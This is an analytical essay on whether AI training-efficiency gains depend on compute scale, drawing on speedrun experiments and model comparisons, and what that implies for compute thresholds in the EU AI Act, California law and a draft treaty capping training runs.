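Contestants search intensively for small savings on a single target, so some records probably depend on quirks of that target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

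Random variation between runs can also look like progress. METR (2026) ran several AI agents on the main contest, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds. The two older models appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the final runs. Two newer models found real improvements. To guard against lucky results, the contest requires enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

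Much of the speedrun's gain seems to carry over to somewhat larger models. In October 2024, contestants applied their methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to the project page on Ecosyste.ms, the model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's earlier reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Around the same date, the methods had made the original 124-million-parameter run about 3.5 times as fast. The two tests measure performance differently, so the two gains are only roughly comparable. Gundlach also finds similar gains at the two sizes, with slightly larger ones in the smaller model.

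Individual methods vary more in how well they scale. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, which came out of the speedrun. But Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some other methods, such as limiting the size of the model's output scores, won't scale.

Gundlach distinguishes "scale-specific" tricks from gains that steadily grow or shrink with compute. For example, a learning rate adjustment may work at only one model size. A gain that disappears in a larger model therefore isn't necessarily part of a smooth trend.

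To avoid this problem, nanochat accepts only changes that work for models of every depth. Karpathy tests many ideas on 12-layer models that take about five minutes to train, and reports that many, but not all, transfer to larger models. The batch size was one exception. The value tuned on 12-layer models was too small for a 26-layer model, and doubling it cut the training time by 5%.

An AI agent that searched for improvements on the 12-layer models had more success. Its changes carried over to a 24-layer model and helped cut the time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog. But none of these tests used more than a few hundred dollars of compute for the final run, so they don't show what would happen near 10^23 FLOP.

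### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho's essay for Epoch AI makes the most direct comparison near 10^23 FLOP, between GPT-3 from 2020 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, slightly more than a small training budget. Ho converts the difference in their MMLU scores into compute, based on how scores rise with pretraining compute among GPT models that don't use step-by-step reasoning. The result is a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

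Distillation could inflate an estimate like this. Researchers usually count the small model's training compute but not the teacher's, so the apparent saving looks as if it came from better methods.

Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP appeared to show threefold progress a year over five years, or 243-fold in total, but had learned from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the teacher's training would multiply the compute by 11 and reduce the gain to 22-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. A developer who can use someone else's teacher still gets the full saving, but only because the other developer has already paid to train it.

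Ho doesn't claim that OpenAI distilled gpt-oss-20b, so the size of this effect is unknown. The comparison also includes gains from post-training and from the extra compute that gpt-oss-20b uses to reason before answering.

### The rates side by side

The table compares these rates. The budgets are approximate and refer to the older method's compute.

| Comparison | Budget | Baseline | Measure of performance | Fall in compute per year |
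|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 10^19 FLOP | GPT-2 recipe, 2019 | Ten benchmarks | 1.24-fold |
| Patel and Han, data only | 10^19 FLOP | OpenWebText, 2019 | Ten benchmarks | 1.51-fold |
| Patel and Han, both together | 10^19 FLOP | GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText | Ten benchmarks | 1.57-fold |
| Speedrun, Gundlach's estimate | 7 × 10^18 FLOP | Smallest GPT-2, reproduced in 2024 but dated to 2019 | Loss on FineWeb | 1.61-fold |
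| Speedrun plus better data and data use | 7 × 10^19 FLOP | Original smallest GPT-2, 2019 | Loss and HellaSwag | 2.2-fold |
| Nanochat, January 2026 | 9 × 10^20 to 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | Largest GPT-2, 2019 | 22 benchmarks | 1.5- to 1.7-fold |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3, 2020 | MMLU | 2- to 5-fold |

At training budgets of about 10^19 FLOP, efficiency has improved 1.57-fold a year since 2019, compared with the headline rate of threefold a year. At the slower rate, the compute needed halves every 18 months instead of every eight. Over six years, the headline rate would give a 729-fold gain, about 50 times what Patel and Han measured.

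Small budgets may not be the only reason for the difference. The widest published range for the headline estimate goes down to 1.5-fold a year, so the rates of 1.57 and 1.61 fall within it. Those rates also cover periods that start after the transformer arrived, but including the transformer doesn't necessarily raise the average rate. Gundlach estimates a 155-fold gain over an LSTM from 2012 to 2023 at about 10^18 FLOP, or 1.58-fold a year. Forethought gets a faster rate, a doubling every 13 months, by spreading a 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025.

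Patel and Han give several other reasons for their low rate. They tested only one recipe and one dataset per year, used easy benchmarks, and left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and text written by human experts. Some innovations also help only in longer contexts or larger runs. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design has made large runs possible by preventing unstable training or easing limits on memory. A run of 10^19 FLOP wouldn't reveal much of that benefit.

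Small-budget progress has still been faster than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict. For 2019 to 2023, those experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain at about 10^18 FLOP, while the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. Gundlach suspects both that contestants tuned some methods too closely to the benchmark and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

The rates closest to the headline figure measure more than better algorithms. The 2.2-fold rate includes gains from no longer wastefully repeating a small dataset, and the gpt-oss-20b comparison may include the benefits of a larger teacher model. The cost of matching the largest GPT-2 has fallen 2.5-fold a year, but part of that drop came from cheaper computing, and GPU rental prices rose in 2026.

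## What scale-dependence implies for compute thresholds and small developers

Lawmakers use training compute as a quick test of which AI models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's frontier AI law starts at 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million a year, according to the National Law Review. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

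A fixed threshold loses its reach when better methods let developers build the same capability with less compute. Scale-dependence seems to slow this loss, by an argument in four steps:

1. The largest efficiency gains grow with training compute.
2. Small developers have therefore gained less than the headline rate implies.
3. Capabilities that now take more compute than a fixed threshold will therefore reach small budgets later than the headline rate predicts.
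4. Fixed thresholds will therefore keep covering those capabilities for longer.

The first two claims mostly hold for the years up to 2023. The third doesn't follow from the second, and the fourth depends on where the threshold is set.

### How much time is at stake

If the training compute needed for a capability starts at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold fall would bring it to the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a 1,000-fold fall would bring it to 10^23, the top of the range of small training budgets. The table shows how long each fall takes at four of the rates discussed earlier.

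| Fall in compute per year | Basis for the rate | Tenfold fall | 100-fold fall | 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Measured at about 10^19 FLOP since 2019 | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 2-fold | Close to Gundlach and colleagues' total up to 2023 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Headline rate | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

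CNAS, a Washington think tank, projects that costs will fall faster, by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. That is fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. If algorithms contribute threefold a year, hardware has to contribute the other 1.3-fold. If algorithms contributed 1.57-fold a year and hardware improved at the same rate, the 1,000-fold fall would take almost ten years. Cheaper chips help small developers, but they don't weaken a threshold stated in FLOP, because a training run still takes as many operations.

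### What small developers have gained

The first claim holds for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, for the Chinchilla correction and, more weakly, for mixture of experts. It doesn't hold for every innovation, and nobody has tested it for reinforcement learning, which is probably the most important recent change.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have seen algorithmic progress closer to the pace of hardware improvement, and the rates measured at small budgets since 2019 support this. But gains at small budgets can still be large. The transformer, for example, greatly helped even a developer with $19 of compute.

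### The gain that erodes a threshold

A small developer's gain depends on how much more capability a fixed budget buys, while a compute threshold's reach depends on how much compute a given capability requires, and the two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a new method cuts compute tenfold in runs of 10^25 FLOP but saves none at 10^20. A capability that used to take slightly more than 10^25 FLOP would then take slightly more than 10^24, so the EU's 10^25 threshold would no longer cover a new model with that capability. The method would help companies that can spend about $2 million on a run, but not university groups that can spend only $190.

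If the method cuts compute tenfold at 10^20 FLOP but saves none at 10^25, small developers gain a great deal and the threshold still covers the same models. Filtering web text shows a milder version of this pattern.

Compute thresholds may not last even though small developers see only small efficiency gains. How long a threshold lasts depends on the gains at the compute level needed for the capability in question, and those may be large.

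Scale-dependence can still delay a capability's arrival at small budgets, because the compute it needs falls more slowly as it gets closer to them. Suppose progress is threefold a year at 10^25 FLOP and 1.57-fold at 10^19, and that the logarithm of the rate changes evenly between them. At 10^22 FLOP, progress would be about 2.2-fold a year. The next table shows how long a capability that now requires 10^25 FLOP would take to reach lower budgets.

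| Compute needed falls from 10^25 FLOP to | 3-fold a year at every budget | Slower at smaller budgets | 1.57-fold a year at every budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years | 2.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4.2 years | 4.7 years | 10.2 years |
| 10^21 FLOP | 8.4 years | 10.7 years | 20.4 years |
| 10^19 FLOP | 12.6 years | 19.0 years | 30.6 years |

In this example, scale-dependence adds only about six weeks to the first tenfold fall in compute but more than six years to the whole fall to 10^19 FLOP. So the third claim in the argument is true for very small budgets, while the fourth is nearly false for a threshold close to the frontier. A regulator who applied the rate measured in small runs to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would expect the first tenfold fall to take more than twice as long as it does.

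The example assumes that the headline rate holds at 10^25 FLOP, but the actual rate there may be higher. Scher's median estimate for catching up with an existing capability was 16-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes ten months.

### Gains that everyone already has

Developers of every size now use transformers and train them on a sensible amount of text. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM no longer reduces the compute needed to reach any capability, because developers would not use an LSTM anyway. Further reductions have to come from new methods, and no one knows whether their gains will depend on scale in the same way.

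Forethought describes this as a changing pool of possible discoveries. Some methods become useful only above a certain budget, so each increase in compute adds methods to the pool. Progress at past budgets is therefore a weak guide to progress at larger ones. If runs eventually reached 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many methods that were of no use at 10^27, and progress could be faster than before even if compute then stopped growing.

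A better argument for expecting slower erosion is that part of the measured progress came from growing budgets. Correcting for this, as Davidson recommends, lowers the reconstructed rate up to 2023 from 2.1-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so a 1,000-fold fall in the compute needed would take 11.8 years instead of 9.3. This argument doesn't depend on small developers, so the delay would apply to thresholds at any level.

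Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect the largest developers to stay ahead even as access widens. They argue that these developers will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and that governments can use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. If efficiency gains grow with scale, a capability will take longer to reach very small budgets than a constant rate suggests, but it may take no longer to reach the next-largest companies.

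### Starting from somebody else's model

Small developers often don't train from scratch. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, whose training compute Scher and colleagues' treaty paper puts at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the lower H100 rental price given earlier, those runs would cost about $8 million and $10 million. A developer who downloads one of these models uses no training compute and still benefits from every gain that depended on the size of the original run.

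Further training can then improve a model a lot. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. If the same proportion holds for R1, the added training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1.3 million. That is more than a small training budget but far below the EU and California compute thresholds.

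Distillation offers a similar shortcut when a developer can get a closed model's answers but not its parameters. When small developers gain a capability depends mainly on when a large developer releases or sells it, up to the level of the best model they can learn from. A compute threshold can still help by applying to the large developer before the release, and this benefit doesn't depend on any estimate of algorithmic progress.

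### A hard cap on training runs

Scale-dependence bears most directly on policy in the debate over banning large training runs. Under the draft treaty, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

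Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability takes. Only a fourfold efficiency gain would bring the compute needed to train DeepSeek-R1 below the ban's threshold. That would take about 15 months if efficiency triples each year, or about three years if it grows 1.57-fold a year. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms that advance AI towards superintelligence.

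The treaty paper supports its research restrictions partly with the claim that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and concedes that such restrictions are "controversial and normally a bad idea". In its August 2026 assessment, Forethought replies that if most past progress depended on growing budgets, that figure is too high for a world in which budgets can't grow. A hard cap on run size would then work better than the treaty paper assumes, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

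The argument is right that a forecast for a capped world should hold compute constant, but the level of the cap also matters. Forethought's slower rate, a doubling of efficiency every 13 months, applies to a constant budget of 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the treaty's limit. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines to 10^24 FLOP gives a total gain over the LSTM of about 14,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.4-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the 2.1-fold a year they calculate for budgets that grew as they did historically.

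A high cap would thus have allowed most of the gain, provided that someone had discovered the transformer. The extrapolation is long, and nearly all of the 14,000-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer. Without that switch, progress at a constant budget would have been slow, whatever the size of that budget. How well a cap would limit progress therefore depends mostly on whether researchers find another method as important as the transformer.

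Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP has revived the question. backslashN, a forum user, called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because developers using unmonitored chips may be closer to dangerous capabilities than planners assumed. Another commenter added that a pause could not last as long, since secret projects would be easier. Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require. He calculated that if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

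Both inputs are guesses. With those numbers, the compute needed for the capability would still have to fall 100-fold to fit under the treaty's limit. That would take about four years at the headline rate, or about six and a half at twofold progress a year. An agreement with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have no margin left.

### How much compute discoveries take

A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues expect it to, because some methods look unimpressive until researchers try them in large runs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that most of the historical evidence suggests otherwise. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. He used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total compute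 of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which would cost roughly $76 today. Those for RMSNorm used 1.4 × 10^20, and those for FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, used 6.2 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they do the same calculations more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran well. Some of these still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across a cluster, required hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s.

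Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. Capping each project's total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, or its hardware at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Counting innovations treats them as equally valuable. Weighting them by their gains would probably strengthen Barnett's conclusion, since the transformer falls well under the GPT-2 cap. Porian and colleagues reproduced the Chinchilla rule without any run above 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Researchers could therefore have found both of the largest known scale-dependent gains in small runs, even though the gains were much larger in big ones. The draft treaty would be looser than the caps Barnett tested, because it limits individual runs. Researchers could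 repeat all the transformer paper's experiments 250 times with the compute of one 10^22 FLOP run.

The list is biased, though, because it includes only successful innovations that developers of open models adopted, and it leaves out later tests at larger scale. A method that loses to its rivals in every small run would probably not appear on it. The compute used for experiments has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that, if this trend continues, the median innovation with non-negligible training compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

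Researchers with little compute might adapt. Barnett expects them to stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for methods that suit small models. That would help small developers but also weaken a compute cap.

These findings are compatible with Forethought's case for a cap. Researchers could keep discovering methods under a cap, but those that work best in large runs would help them less. A treaty's designers would still have to decide whether the remaining gains are small enough to tolerate without restricting research.

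The opposite policy looks harder to carry out. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while holding back algorithmic progress. But Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to find, because larger gains are harder to miss. If future methods resemble the transformer, as this argument requires, larger runs would make algorithmic progress harder to suppress every year.

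### Why thresholds can fail anyway

Even if regulators knew the correct rate of progress in pretraining, they could not tell how long a compute threshold will last. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI notes that policymakers could simply update the threshold from time to time if pretraining efficiency were the only problem. The harder problem is that training compute has become a worse proxy for what a model can do.

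Reasoning training is the clearest example of a capability gain that a compute threshold can miss. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH test. GPT-4o scored 48% and 50%. Epoch AI guesses that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. If both guesses are right, a threshold that adds the two together would count less than 10% more compute for o1 than for pretraining alone.

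Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons across companies are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the evaluation settings varied.

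Rules also often don't count the compute used for training a teacher model or for the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. The EU counts such text generation, but the 2023 American executive order, since revoked, did not.

A model's capability can also rise after training. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI institute (AISI), reports that letting agents use more compute while they work changes both the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. Coding tools and web access have a similar effect. A model can therefore become more dangerous without any additional training compute.

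OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limiting pretraining loss instead. Companies would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. This limit would not require forecasting algorithmic progress, because a better method lowers the loss whether or not its gain depends on scale. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. According to Radar Digital, he also worries that limiting only pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment risks.

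Compute still has practical advantages. Epoch AI notes that developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the number means the same thing at every company. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer evaluation. Some error in the filter is tolerable as long as the evaluation that follows is sound.

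### Raising or lowering the number

Before updating a compute threshold, a regulator has to decide what it is for. If it is meant to cover a fixed capability, the regulator has to lower it as methods improve, at the rate of algorithmic progress at that capability's compute level, but if it is meant to cover only the leading developers, the regulator has to raise it as their budgets grow.

California's law has the second purpose. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions each year so that they apply to developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to its *transparency in frontier ai act*. For that purpose, it hardly matters how fast the compute needed for old capabilities falls. Even so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The company would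 remain covered if it had trained one model above that threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator may therefore have to supervise a growing number of models while dangerous capabilities become achievable with less compute than the threshold.

Lowering the threshold burdens smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. Sacks argued that this is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers. At the rental prices given earlier, such a run costs about $19 million to $25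 million, so the rule would not affect anyone with a small training budget as defined here. The draft treaty's monitoring would affect some of them, since it starts at 10^22 FLOP, or about $19,000.

California may soon rely less on compute thresholds. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards that apply to every developer would still cover them all as training gets cheaper, but the state would have to decide how much to require of a group whose largest training run costs a few hundred dollars.
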